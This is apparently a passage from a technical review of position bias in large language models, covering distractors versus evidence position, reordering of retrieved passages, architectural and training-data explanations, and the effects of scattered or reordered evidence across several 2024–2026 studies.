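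GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on the eight-needle test with prompts of at least half a million tokens. If the needles were spread evenly and the model failed completely in even a tenth of the prompt, it couldn't have scored above 90%. So there is probably no large part of the prompt where it fails at lookup, though this evidence is indirect. Position could still matter a lot for questions that require reasoning over a prompt that long.

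### Noise compared with position

A gold passage in the middle of the prompt has two disadvantages, its position and the noise around it. *LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared them using 500 questions from Natural Questions and the model LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. With the gold passage alone, the model gave the exact answer to 43.2% of the questions. Adding nine noise passages lowered this by 17 to 21 points, to between 22.2% and 26.6%, depending on where the gold passage was. Moving the gold passage changed the score by at most 4.4 points.

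LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and can take only 4,096 tokens, so these results come from a model that is weak by current standards. It answered 23.6% of the questions closed-book, with no passages in the prompt, so adding the gold passage surrounded by noise hardly raised its score. With only noise passages in the prompt, it scored 8.0%.

Noise doesn't always reduce performance more than position does. The 2023 results allow the same comparison for stronger models of that time. In the next table, the loss from noise is the drop in performance when 19 distractors are added and the gold document is in its best position. The loss from position is the further drop when the gold document is moved to its worst position.

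| Model | Cost of noise (points) | Cost of position (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 12.5 | 22.0 |
| LongChat-13B | 14.8 | 16.1 |
| Claude-1.3 | 16.0 | 4.2 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 25.6 | 4.5 |

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, moving the document did more harm than adding the distractors. For Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct, adding the distractors did roughly four and six times as much harm, respectively, as moving the document. The harm from distractors includes the effect of a longer prompt. The effects of distractors and position also interact, because position can't matter much unless the prompt contains other text besides the evidence.

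Because position gaps in 2026 are small, noise is probably the larger problem for most current models, at least in short prompts. Hard distractors still lower the scores of many 2025 and 2026 models by more than the 2 to 4 points that most models lost to position in the study by Li and colleagues. But no study here measures both effects on the same recent flagship model.

### Real search results

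Because models best used evidence at the start or end of the prompt, Liu and colleagues suggested that search systems could move relevant documents closer to the start. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025), Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues tested whether such reordering works.

They began with controlled prompts of five passages, using questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of questions about less famous people and things. They separated hard distractors from weak ones by their distracting-effect score, with the same cutoffs as Amiraz and colleagues. When a prompt contained one hard distractor, four weak ones and no gold document, Qwen2.5-7B was more likely to answer instead of abstaining if the hard distractor came first or last. The distracting effect was 36 to 44% in those positions and 28 to 34% in the middle ones. Position therefore changes the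 effect of a hard distractor in the same way as it changes the effect of the gold document.

They then put the gold document in the prompt too. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Hard distractor | Gold 1st | Gold 2nd | Gold 3rd | Gold 4th | Gold 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| In 3rd position | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
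| In 5th position | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

A hard distractor in the middle (third place) lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average, and one at the end (fifth place) lowered it by about 7. When the gold document was in fourth place, however, the distractor did slightly less harm at the end than in the middle.

Qwen had the strongest position bias of the four models. The three Llama models had flatter curves, and Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained them to handle evidence in any position. They suggest that memory may also explain the flatter curves. Llama-3.3-70B answered 92.2% of the TriviaQA questions closed-book, and a model that can answer without the evidence can do so wherever the evidence is. On PopQA, where closed-book scores were much lower, the three smaller models showed stronger position effects. A flat curve on familiar questions can therefore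 conceal a bias. Li and colleagues give no closed-book scores for their multi-document questions, so memory may have flattened some of their curves too.

#### What happened when the passages were reordered

For the realistic test, Cuconasu and colleagues put the top five or ten search results into the prompt. These results may include several relevant passages or none. With embedding-based search, the top ten results included at least one hard distractor for 62.8% of the questions. Adding a reranker raised this to 65.5%. Simple word matching returned hard distractors for only 50.5% of the questions, but it also found fewer relevant passages.

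They compared five orders:

- **Search order** puts the top result first.
- **Reversed** puts the top result last, next to the question.
- **Shuffled** is random.
- **Best for evidence** puts the top results where the model had used evidence best in the controlled test. For Qwen with five passages, the top result went into fifth place, the next into first place, and so on.
- **Least distracting** puts the top results where distractors had done the least harm.

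The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the embedding-based search program and the reranker, averaged over the three question sets.

| Model | Passages | Search order | Reversed | Shuffled | Best for evidence | Least distracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
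| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.4 | 71.3 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 64.5 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 65.8 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 68.5 | 70.8 | 70.1 | 68.8 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 75.7 | 76.1 | 74.3 |

No order in the table differed significantly from shuffling. Cuconasu and colleagues also tested Qwen with three other search set-ups and found one significant difference. With ten passages from the embedding-based program and no reranker, the order best for evidence scored 71.0%, against 68.9% for shuffling. That makes one significant result in 56 comparisons, fewer than the two or three expected by chance.

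#### Why the effects can cancel

Cuconasu and colleagues attribute this to how search programs rank passages. Relevant passages and hard distractors both resemble the question, so both tend to rank near the top. Putting the top results in the best positions therefore favors both.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a prompt contains one gold document, one hard distractor and several weak passages, and the model takes its answer from either the gold document or the distractor. Each of these two has a weight of 3 at an edge of the prompt and 2 in the middle, and the model chooses between them with probability proportional to their weights.

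| Gold document | Hard distractor | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Edge (3) | Middle (2) | 3/5 = 60% |
| Edge (3) | Edge (3) | 3/6 = 50% |
| Middle (2) | Middle (2) | 2/4 = 50% |
| Middle (2) | Edge (3) | 2/5 = 40% |

If the search program ranks both documents at the top, moving the top results to the edges gives 50%. Shuffling produces all four cases, and since the 60% and 40% cases are equally likely, it also averages 50%. To get 60%, the system would have to identify which of the two documents is the gold one, and then it could leave the distractor out.

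This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it firmly, because reordering could not have helped much. In the controlled test without a hard distractor, Qwen averaged 80.3% over the five positions and reached 82.7% at the best one, so always putting the evidence there would have gained only 2.4 points over shuffling. With real search results, the gain was 0.7 points for five passages. Reordering can't help when a prompt has no relevant passage, and when it has several, one will often be near an edge anyway.

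Cuconasu and colleagues don't discuss another pattern in the table. Search order scored lowest, or tied for lowest, in seven of the eight rows, and averaged 1.1 points below shuffling. The rows share the same questions, so they aren't independent evidence. If the pattern is real, putting the best result first, as Liu and colleagues suggested, would be slightly worse than putting it last.

#### Choosing documents instead of ordering them

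Scoring documents for relevance could help a system choose which ones to include in the prompt or how to order them, and *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates these two benefits. On a set of questions with conflicting documents, scoring raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 11.4 points when only three documents fit into the prompt. When ten fit, almost no documents had to be left out, so the scores could change little besides the order, and the gain fell to 2.1 points. For Mistral-7B, the gains were 7.6 and 1.3 points.

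In further tests, the selected documents helped at least as much in their original order as in order of relevance, which agrees with the results of Cuconasu and colleagues. The likely reason is that leaving out a distractor removes its harm wherever it would have appeared.

Reordering may be more useful when the prompt contains many more passages. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) cites a study by Jin and colleagues (2025) in which simple reordering reduced both the harm from distractors and models' poorer use of evidence in the middle of long prompts. Cuconasu and colleagues used at most ten passages, so both findings can be right.

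### A real fault or an effect of artificial tests?

Much of this evidence fits two interpretations. Position bias may be a real fault in the models, and search systems may hide it by returning distractors along with the evidence. Or the bias may arise mainly in artificial prompts, where researchers move a single gold document among clearly wrong passages.

The bias also seems to exist outside the standard experiment. It appears in lists of random strings, fact-checking and questions about images. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) analyzed seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and found that when a prompt contains several pieces of evidence, the earlier ones contribute more to the answer in all seven. The paper measured influence rather than accuracy, so this result doesn't show that the models answered more questions wrongly.

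The bias is also strong enough in some models to exploit. *GOLD PANNING* (2025) describes a method that measures how well a model identifies relevant documents at each position, then reshuffles 100 documents over eight rounds to use the best positions. The method beat random reshuffling most clearly for models with a strong position bias. It had no advantage for Gemma-3-27B, because that model had no position bias.

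Other results suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on the test. When Behera and colleagues changed the prompt template, the primacy of one small model fell from 7.0 points to 0.5. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) reports that models relied more on the first documents when the documents were in ranked order and the prompt said so. When the documents were shuffled, the models drew on all positions about equally. Some of what looks like a preference for the start may therefore be a reasonable response to being told that the best results come first. The prompts in that study were short, which may also have helped the models use all positions.

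Many models probably do have a position bias, but with a current model and a few thousand tokens of text, it usually lowers accuracy by only a few points. Someone building a search system will gain more by removing distractors than by looking for the best order. The bias can still harm individual users when its effects cancel out on average. In the invented example, average accuracy stays at 50%, but a user who asks a single question has between a 40% and 60% chance of getting a correct answer, depending on the order.

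The masking also depends on the search program. If someone puts a whole contract into the prompt and asks about one clause, the clause's position depends on how the contract is written. Nothing moves similar but misleading clauses into equally good positions, so the effects have no particular reason to cancel. A long contract also brings the prompt closer to the lengths at which the newest models have no published position curves.

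## Why do models favour the beginning and end of a prompt?

Position curves show that evidence in the middle of a prompt can be harder to use, but they don't show why. Researchers have proposed three explanations: the transformer's design, the training data, and attention weights that depend on a document's position as well as its content.

### Paths through the layers

The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model predicts the next token from its representation of the last token, so any evidence it uses has to reach that token. This happens over many layers, and in each one, information can stay where it is or move to a later token.

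Suppose a prompt has four tokens and the model has two layers. After the first layer, information from token 1 can be at any of the four tokens, and the second layer can carry it from there to token 4. That makes four paths. Token 2 has three paths, token 3 has two and token 4 has one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, give the general rule. In a model with $H$ layers, the number of paths from a token $d$ places before the last one is

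$$\binom{H-1+d}{d}$$

In a 24-layer model, a token three places back has 2,600 paths to the current token. The number of paths grows with distance, so it favours the start of the prompt but not the end.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, a theory from March 2026, gives each path a weight. It assumes that every token divides its attention equally among itself and the tokens before it, so token 4 gives each token a weight of 1/4, token 3 gives 1/3, and so on. The weight of a path is the product of the weights along it. Token 1's share of the influence on token 4 is then

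$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4}\right) \approx 0.52$$

The theory also includes skip connections, which carry each token's representation past a layer unchanged. The last row of the table assumes they supply half of each layer's output.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paths | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Share of influence, attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
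| Share of influence, with skip connections | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

With skip connections, the first and last tokens have the most influence.

Chowdhury argues that this U-shape exists before any training. A new model starts with random weights, so its attention is close to even, as the theory assumes. Chowdhury tested the argument by giving the 24-layer design of Qwen2-0.5B random weights and a prompt of 2,048 tokens, then measuring how much a tiny change to each token changed the output. The resulting curve was U-shaped, and the ranking of positions by influence almost exactly matched the prediction (a rank correlation of 0.99). Removing RoPE, which this model uses to encode the distance between tokens, hardly changed the curve. Untrained GPT-2 models had the same shape.

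An untrained model can't answer questions, so these curves show influence rather than accuracy. They also explain why models favour the start of a prompt better than why they favour the end. In the toy example, influence falls steadily from token 1 to token 3, and only the last token breaks the pattern. In longer prompts, the skip connections also produce a spike at a single token. When the question comes last, that token belongs to the question or an instruction, so a gold document doesn't benefit from the spike even if it is the last document. In the trained version of Qwen2-0.5B, the high influence at the end extended over the last 10 to 15% of the prompt. Training therefore seems to have created at least part of any advantage a document has at the end.

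The theory's most important omission is learned matching between the question and the evidence, which is how a model finds the right passage. It also omits normalization and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In the trained Qwen2-0.5B, the most influential positions had roughly 1,000 times the influence of the least influential ones, up from about 100 times before training. But raising a token's attention score by 7 multiplies its term in the attention formula by about 1,100, so a good match could in principle make up for a bad position. This may be why most current models lose only a few points of accuracy when the evidence is in the middle of a short prompt. Chowdhury accepts that influence doesn't directly measure retrieval accuracy, but still calls the problem a "structural inevitability", a stronger claim than the results support.

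### Influence in trained models

Many models also use positional encodings that reduce attention to distant tokens. One might credit these with the advantage of the end and the mask with the advantage of the start. Wu and colleagues calculated the combined effect for an encoding that shrinks attention by a factor of $e^{-m}$ with each token of distance. Without skip connections, the influence of a token $d$ places back is roughly proportional to

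$$\binom{H-1+d}{d}\, e^{-md}$$

This has a single peak, about $d = (H-1)/(e^m - 1)$ tokens before the end. With 24 layers and $m = 0.1$, that is about 219 tokens. In a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the curve therefore has one hump instead of being high at both ends.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, combine the mask, the positional encodings and the skip connections. They describe each layer $t$ as

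$$R_t = (1-\lambda_t)\, I + \lambda_t A_t$$

where $A_t$ describes how attention moves information between tokens, $I$ leaves everything in place, and $\lambda_t$ is the share that attention contributes. Multiplying these matrices over all layers gives each token's influence on the last one. Instead of assuming one value of $\lambda_t$ for every layer, the team measured it in ten trained models.

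The predictions came close to the influence the team measured separately. On average, the predicted influence would have to shift by 9% of the prompt's length to match the measurements, compared with 62% without skip connections and 60% with a fixed share of one half. A share of one half works for two layers, but over 24 layers the direct path for the last token would keep only one part in 17 million of its weight.

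Herasimchyk and colleagues also made attention stronger or weaker relative to the skip connections in six models. Their theory correctly predicted whether the influence of the start and the end would rise or fall in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that the architecture affects influence in trained models. But Chowdhury objects that shares from trained models can't show how much of the U-shape was there before training. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link between influence and accuracy to future work.

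### What the training data rewards

If architecture alone explained the curves, models of the same design should have similar ones whatever they were trained on. In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from scratch on tasks that psychologists use to study human memory. Each model was trained on 100,000 lists of 64 random nouns.

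- **Free recall:** the model repeats the whole list in any order, so every position matters equally.
- **Running span:** the model repeats only the last few nouns, with the number chosen at random from one to seven. The last noun is always part of the answer, but the seventh from the end is needed in only one trial out of seven.
- **Combined:** the model does both.

After training on free recall, all three models remembered nearly every noun but tended to list the earliest ones first. Salvatore and colleagues call this primacy, although it affects the order of recall, not its accuracy. Training on running span produced recency. After the combined training, both GPT-2 models recalled the beginning and end of the list more accurately than the middle. Llama still recalled almost everything, but it began its answers from either end of the list.

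Another task was closer to ordinary language modeling. The models saw 64 symbols, then a short stretch of the same sequence followed by blanks to fill in. Accuracy was near its maximum whether the stretches came from anywhere in the sequence or mostly from the end. When training combined both kinds, the GPT-2 models developed a clear U-shape and Llama a much smaller one.

The training task directly explains the recency in these experiments but not the primacy. Free recall gives every noun the same importance, so something in the models must favor the start. Salvatore and colleagues found that T5, whose encoder lets tokens draw on both earlier and later tokens, was about equally likely to begin recalling from anywhere in the list. A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time, strongly favored the start. Reading in one direction seems to contribute, but it can't be sufficient, because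 state-space models also read left to right and lack the start advantage.

Wu and colleagues varied the position of the evidence during training. They gave small networks eight labelled items and then another item, and the networks had to give the label of the one that matched it. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere in the training examples, the networks favoured early items, and those with more layers did so more strongly. A U-shaped preference for both ends appeared only when the match in the training examples was always either first or last. With positional encodings, the networks could also learn to favour the middle if the match was more often there in training.

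These experiments show that training data can create a U-shape, but not that ordinary text does. They used lists of nouns and labeled items, which have little in common with web pages and books. Wu and colleagues suggest that people often put important information at the start and end of what they write, but acknowledge that the position bias of natural language is still unclear.

### Attention that follows position

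The bias also appears in the attention weights of finished models. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) gave Vicuna-7B prompts of 20 documents with the gold document in tenth place, and looked at the questions it got wrong. Documents near the beginning and end received more attention than those in the middle, even after the team shuffled them. The document that the wrong answer most resembled was in the half that received more attention 74% of the time. The tenth document still received clearly more attention when it was the gold one, so the model hadn't missed the evidence entirely.

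Hsieh and colleagues therefore treat the attention to a document $x$ in position $k$ as a sum of relevance, position bias and noise:

$$\text{Attn}(x, k) = \text{rel}(x) + \text{bias}(k) + \varepsilon$$

To estimate the bias, they put the same dummy document in each position and record the attention it receives. Its relevance never changes, so any differences should come from its position. They then subtract the attention the dummy receives from the attention the real document receives in the same position.

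In an invented example, the first document receives 9 units of attention and the gold document, in the middle, receives 5. The dummy receives 8 units in first place and 2 in the middle. Subtracting the dummy's attention at each position leaves 1 unit for the first document and 3 for the gold document. The method then redistributes the model's attention among the documents according to these corrected values. It requires one extra run of the model for each position.

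When the gold document was in the middle of 20 documents, raw attention ranked it among the top three in 20.5% of cases, not far above the 15% expected by chance, while corrected attention did so in 68.3%. Redistributing the attention raised accuracy for gold documents in the middle by 6 to 15 percentage points across two question sets and two models, Vicuna-7B and Tulu-2-7B.

Changing the attention improved the answers, so biased attention is probably a cause of the errors and not just a side effect. But the gain doesn't measure position bias alone. Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases tested, which included gold documents at the beginning and end, where removing the bias should help little or even hurt. The method also concentrates attention on the most relevant documents, which could help anywhere in the prompt.

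#### Correcting the bias before reordering

A June 2026 paper, *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested a similar correction on attention sorting. This method measures how much attention each document receives, moves the most attended ones to the end of the prompt, and repeats this up to five times. If the repeats are needed only because position distorts the attention, one pass with corrected scores should be enough. The paper estimates the bias from the less attended documents in the same prompt, then subtracts it from the scores or divides the scores by it. The table gives the percentage of 600 questions answered correctly, with prompts of about 28,000 tokens.

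| Model | No sorting | One pass | One pass, corrected | Five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-32K | 72.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K | 35.8 | 47.2 | 55.8 | 70.7 |

LLaMA-2 needed almost no correction, because one ordinary pass already moved the gold document nearly to the end. For the YaRN model, which strongly favours the end of the prompt, the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one pass and five. Either position bias wasn't the only thing making the gold document hard to pick out, or a simple correction doesn't fully account for that bias.

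An automated research system ran these experiments and wrote most of the paper. It tested only two old models on one benchmark. It also chose its settings using the same questions on which it reports results. This should make the correction look more effective than it is, so the shortfall is more convincing.

#### Does the bias depend on the words?

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) tested whether a text's content affects positional bias in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*. They moved a ten-word window across texts and measured how much each position contributed to the predicted next word at each layer of four trained models, including Llama-3-8B. The results were almost identical when they scrambled the words, so the average preference for certain positions doesn't depend on the text's meaning. It could still come from either the architecture or the training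 data, because the models were already trained.

In the same experiment, recency grew stronger in later layers, while primacy was weak and faded. This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues' finding that extra layers favor the start, but both results can be right because Rahimi and colleagues measured where useful information is at each layer, while the path count traces it back to its original token. By the last layer, useful information has to be at the last token, whichever word it came from.

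### What would tell the explanations apart?

Biased attention explains how a trained model misses evidence, but not how the attention became biased. Hsieh and colleagues say the root cause could be the training data, the architecture or the optimization process.

To separate the effects of architecture and data, researchers could train two large models of the same design from scratch, one on texts that spread useful information evenly and the other on texts that put it mostly at the beginning and end. If only the second model had a U-shaped accuracy curve, the data would be responsible. If both did, the architecture would be the better explanation. Wu and colleagues came closest to this test with small networks, but their result was mixed. With balanced data, the start advantage remained but the U-shape disappeared. None of these studies runs the test on a large language model.

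Retraining an existing model takes much less compute. In *LongCrafter* (July 2026), Yuan, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 2,000 examples based on long texts. Many of the questions require evidence from several parts of a text, and the answers quote each piece. In the standard position test with 20 documents, the fine-tuned models found the gold document almost every time in all five positions.

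The same two base models did worse after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples from other training sets. Their accuracy fell as the gold document moved later in the prompt, to about 40% for one version of Qwen and 71% for one version of Llama. These curves slope downwards instead of forming a U, so the experiment mostly shows a preference for the start being removed.

Learning from evidence scattered through long texts may have flattened the curve, but the examples also differed from the other training sets in their tasks and quotations. Yuan and colleagues tested removing the quotations and using easier or less varied tasks, but these tests don't isolate the effect of the evidence's position.

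The experiment shows that training can remove position bias, but not where the bias came from. The accuracy curve would be flat whether training offset a tendency built into the architecture or undid one learned in earlier training. But the mask, number of layers and skip connections can't determine the curve on their own, because they were the same in the successful and unsuccessful versions of each model. The same argument applies to the small position gaps of 2026, since most current models are still transformers with causal masks and skip connections.

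The three explanations are compatible. The architecture may give a new model a tendency to favour certain positions, which training then strengthens or weakens, and the finished model's attention weights reflect both. Salvatore and colleagues found signs of this in their study of attention sinks. These are tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning, usually at the very start of the prompt. Disrupting the layers in which the first token was a strong sink removed the U-shape from both GPT-2 models after the combined training, but it barely changed recall in the running-span task.

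Disrupting whole layers is a crude method, and it lowered the GPT-2 models' recall across the entire list, not just at the start. But disrupting attention to other positions caused only local losses, so the advantage for items at the start apparently depended on attention to the first token in particular, even though the free-recall task gave that token no special importance.

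## Does the arrangement of the evidence change the answer?

A position test moves one gold document and leaves everything else in place. Many questions need two or more pieces of evidence, and a model's answer may also depend on how far apart the pieces are and which comes first. Suppose the question is "In which city is Lena Orth's employer?" One passage states that Orth works at the Marlow Institute, and another that the Marlow Institute is in Bergen. These facts are invented, so a model can't know them from training. The two passages can be next to each other or thousands of tokens apart, in either order. The question can go above or below them, and the facts can be sentences or rows in a table.

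Testers can therefore change the layout in four ways, each of which has side effects.

| Manipulation | What changes | What the tester keeps the same | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering | Distance between the facts | Wording, other passages, question, total length | Each fact's depth in the prompt |
| Order | Which fact comes first | All of the above, and the places the facts occupy | Almost none if the facts are equally long |
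| Place of the question | Question before, after or on both sides of the documents | Documents and their order | Distance from the question to each document; extra length if it appears twice |
| Format | Prose, list, table or labeled data | Facts and their order | Number of tokens; distance between a label and its value |

### Facts side by side or far apart

Scattering the facts can lower accuracy for two reasons. One fact may land where the model tends to miss it, which is ordinary position bias, or the model may find both facts but fail to connect them across the distance. Only the second is an effect of scattering itself. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* pairs a lookup question with a reasoning question about the same problem and reports that position effects in reasoning largely come from position effects in lookup, which suggests that the first reason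 matters a great deal.

Baker and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-7B, a small open model, prompts with 20 documents each. For questions that needed two of the documents, those two were either neighbors (5th and 6th, for instance) or four to five places apart (5th and 10th). Both models did better on average when the needed documents were neighbors.

That average overstates the effect of distance. The neighboring pairs include the 1st and 2nd documents and the 19th and 20th, so in some prompts both gold documents were in favored positions, an advantage none of the separated pairs has. It is fairer to compare each separated pair with the average of two neighboring pairs at nearly the same depths, such as 5th–6th and 10th–11th for the 5th and 10th documents. The table shows both comparisons, calculated from the published scores. Its last column is the average over all four separated pairs.

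| Model | Questions | Correct with neighbors (%) | Points lost when separated | Points lost at matching depths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | HotpotQA | 73.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 61.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | MuSiQue | 47.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| MPT-7B | HotpotQA | 49.3 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| MPT-7B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 29.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| MPT-7B | MuSiQue | 26.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

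At matching depths, greater distance between the facts lowered scores by about 1 point in most cases, and by 6 points for MPT-7B on HotpotQA. But five places in these prompts span only a few hundred words, so the experiment doesn't test facts that are far apart.

*Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024) introduced LongPiBench, a test for much longer prompts. Each prompt has about ten relevant pieces of information in 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The test separately varies how close the pieces are to the end of the prompt and how far apart they are, with 16 steps for each. This design can separate a drop caused by position from one caused by spacing, and the paper's title states its conclusion that spacing matters.

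#### Ten facts in a full context window

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, filled the context windows of four 2025 models with Honoré de Balzac's novels and added invented facts about fictional characters. The prompts ranged from 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3.2 to a million for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some questions required the models to retrieve the invented facts, and others to draw a conclusion from them.

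In one experiment, the team put the facts in a single paragraph and placed it at ten different depths. In another, it scattered ten facts according to nine statistical distributions. For example, a uniform distribution spreads the facts evenly, an arcsine distribution puts most of them near the two ends, and a Lorentzian distribution puts most of them around the middle. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the paragraph, averaged over all depths, and for five of the distributions. The first number in each cell is for facts and the second for conclusions.

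| Model | One paragraph | Evenly spread | Near the start | Near the end | Near both ends | Around the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 / 98 | 90 / 100 | 80 / 90 | 80 / 90 | 80 / 100 | 80 / 70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 89 / 88 | 100 / 90 | 90 / 100 | 80 / 90 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 / 48 | 30 / 0 | 60 / 60 | 60 / 30 | 40 / 20 | 50 / 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99 / 92 | 100 / 80 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 80 | 90 / 80 | 100 / 80 |

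Ebrahimzadeh and Salili conclude that some models suffer a "Distributional Collapse" when evidence is dispersed. GPT-5 mini, one of their two main examples, doesn't fit this description. It did very well when the facts were evenly spread or split between the two ends but failed completely when most were close together in the middle, which looks like a problem with position.

GPT-5 mini's low score might also reflect a single refusal. The model answers all 30 questions in one response. Ten of the questions have no answer in the text, and the model got those ten right and the other 20 wrong. A model that replied "not mentioned" to everything would get the same score. The team reports a probability of about 1 in 100,000 that chance explains the difference between facts near both ends and facts around the middle, but this calculation treats ten answers from one response as ten separate trials.

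The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 are better evidence that scattering matters. It correctly answered 68% of the questions about facts when the facts formed one paragraph and 30% when they were spread evenly. Its scores on questions about conclusions were 48% and 0%. It also did worse when the facts were split between both ends than when they were gathered near one end, although position bias alone should make both ends easy. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili argue from this result that scattering itself lowers scores. They may be right about this model, but each scattered result again comes from a single response to ten questions of each kind. Spreading the facts evenly changed the scores of Gemini and DeepSeek by about one question in ten or less.

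#### Scattered evidence in real documents

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, studied questions whose evidence was already scattered. They collected 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, with contexts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and located the evidence for each one. Suppose a context has $L$ tokens, of which $S$ are evidence, and the stretch from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last has $H$ tokens. They define dispersion as

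$$\text{dispersion} = \frac{H - S}{L - S}$$

Dispersion is the share of the other text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. Two 500-token passages in a 100,000-token context have a dispersion of 0 if they are next to each other, and 0.5 if 49,500 of the 99,000 other tokens lie between them. Dispersion doesn't depend on how the pieces are arranged within that stretch, so ten evenly spread pieces can have the same dispersion as nine at the start and one at the end.

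Four 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered every question three times. A regression estimated how the score changes with each property when the other properties, the task and the model stay the same. For each property, the table compares a question at the 25th percentile within its task with one at the 75th. Reasoning depth is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step depends on the one before.

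| Property | Change in score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the context that is evidence | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Context length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |

Dispersion has the smallest effect, but the intervals overlap, so the ranking isn't firm. The ranking also depends on the mix of tasks. In the nine tasks where reasoning depth varied enough to compare, depth had the largest effect, about 3 points, and dispersion again had the smallest, 0.8 points.

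Long contexts also did more harm when the evidence was scattered. Going from a fairly short context to a fairly long one lowered the predicted score by 1.1 points when dispersion was low and 2.0 points when it was high. The paper's summary states that performance "degrades sharply" in the second case, which is strong wording for a 2-point drop. Combinations of properties had larger effects. Questions in the top third of their task for both dispersion and amount of evidence scored 6.5 points lower, relative to the average for their task, than questions in the bottom third for both.

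These figures compare different questions rather than the same question in two layouts. A question whose evidence runs through a whole financial report may be harder for other reasons, and Qin and colleagues accept that their results can't show cause and effect. The true effect of scattering could also be larger than their estimate. For many of the questions, a language model marked the evidence and was told to include even loosely related passages. One passage far from the rest can greatly raise the measured dispersion, and random errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller.

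Scattering the evidence therefore probably lowers current models' scores, usually by a few points at most. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost much more, which suggests that a model working at the limit of its context window can be an exception, but that test needs to be repeated with more than one response per layout.

### Facts in or out of order

Swapping two equally long facts changes the prompt less than any other manipulation. The evidence stays in the same two places, the same distance apart, so neither position bias nor scattering can explain a change in the answer.

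To find Orth's city, a reader has to identify Orth's employer and then find its location. If the passage about Orth comes first, the facts appear in that order. If the passage about the institute comes first, a reader doesn't yet know why Bergen matters, but a person can look back after reading about Orth. In a transformer with a causal mask, the tokens of the first passage can't attend to the second, so the model has to make the connection at a later token.

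*Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) tested models on reasoning problems whose solutions don't depend on the order of the premises. Models did best when the premises appeared in the order the solution uses them. Performance dropped by over 30% when solving the problem required going back and forth through the text. The effect also appeared in R-GSM, a set of math word problems. People prefer ordered premises too, but the models were much more sensitive to order.

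The paper suggests that the cause could be token-by-token generation, the training objective or the training data, but does not settle which. It tests premises in short problems, not facts spread over a long prompt. The models it tests date from early 2024 or before, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current models. A model in reasoning mode can restate the facts in a convenient order before it answers, which might remove much of the problem.

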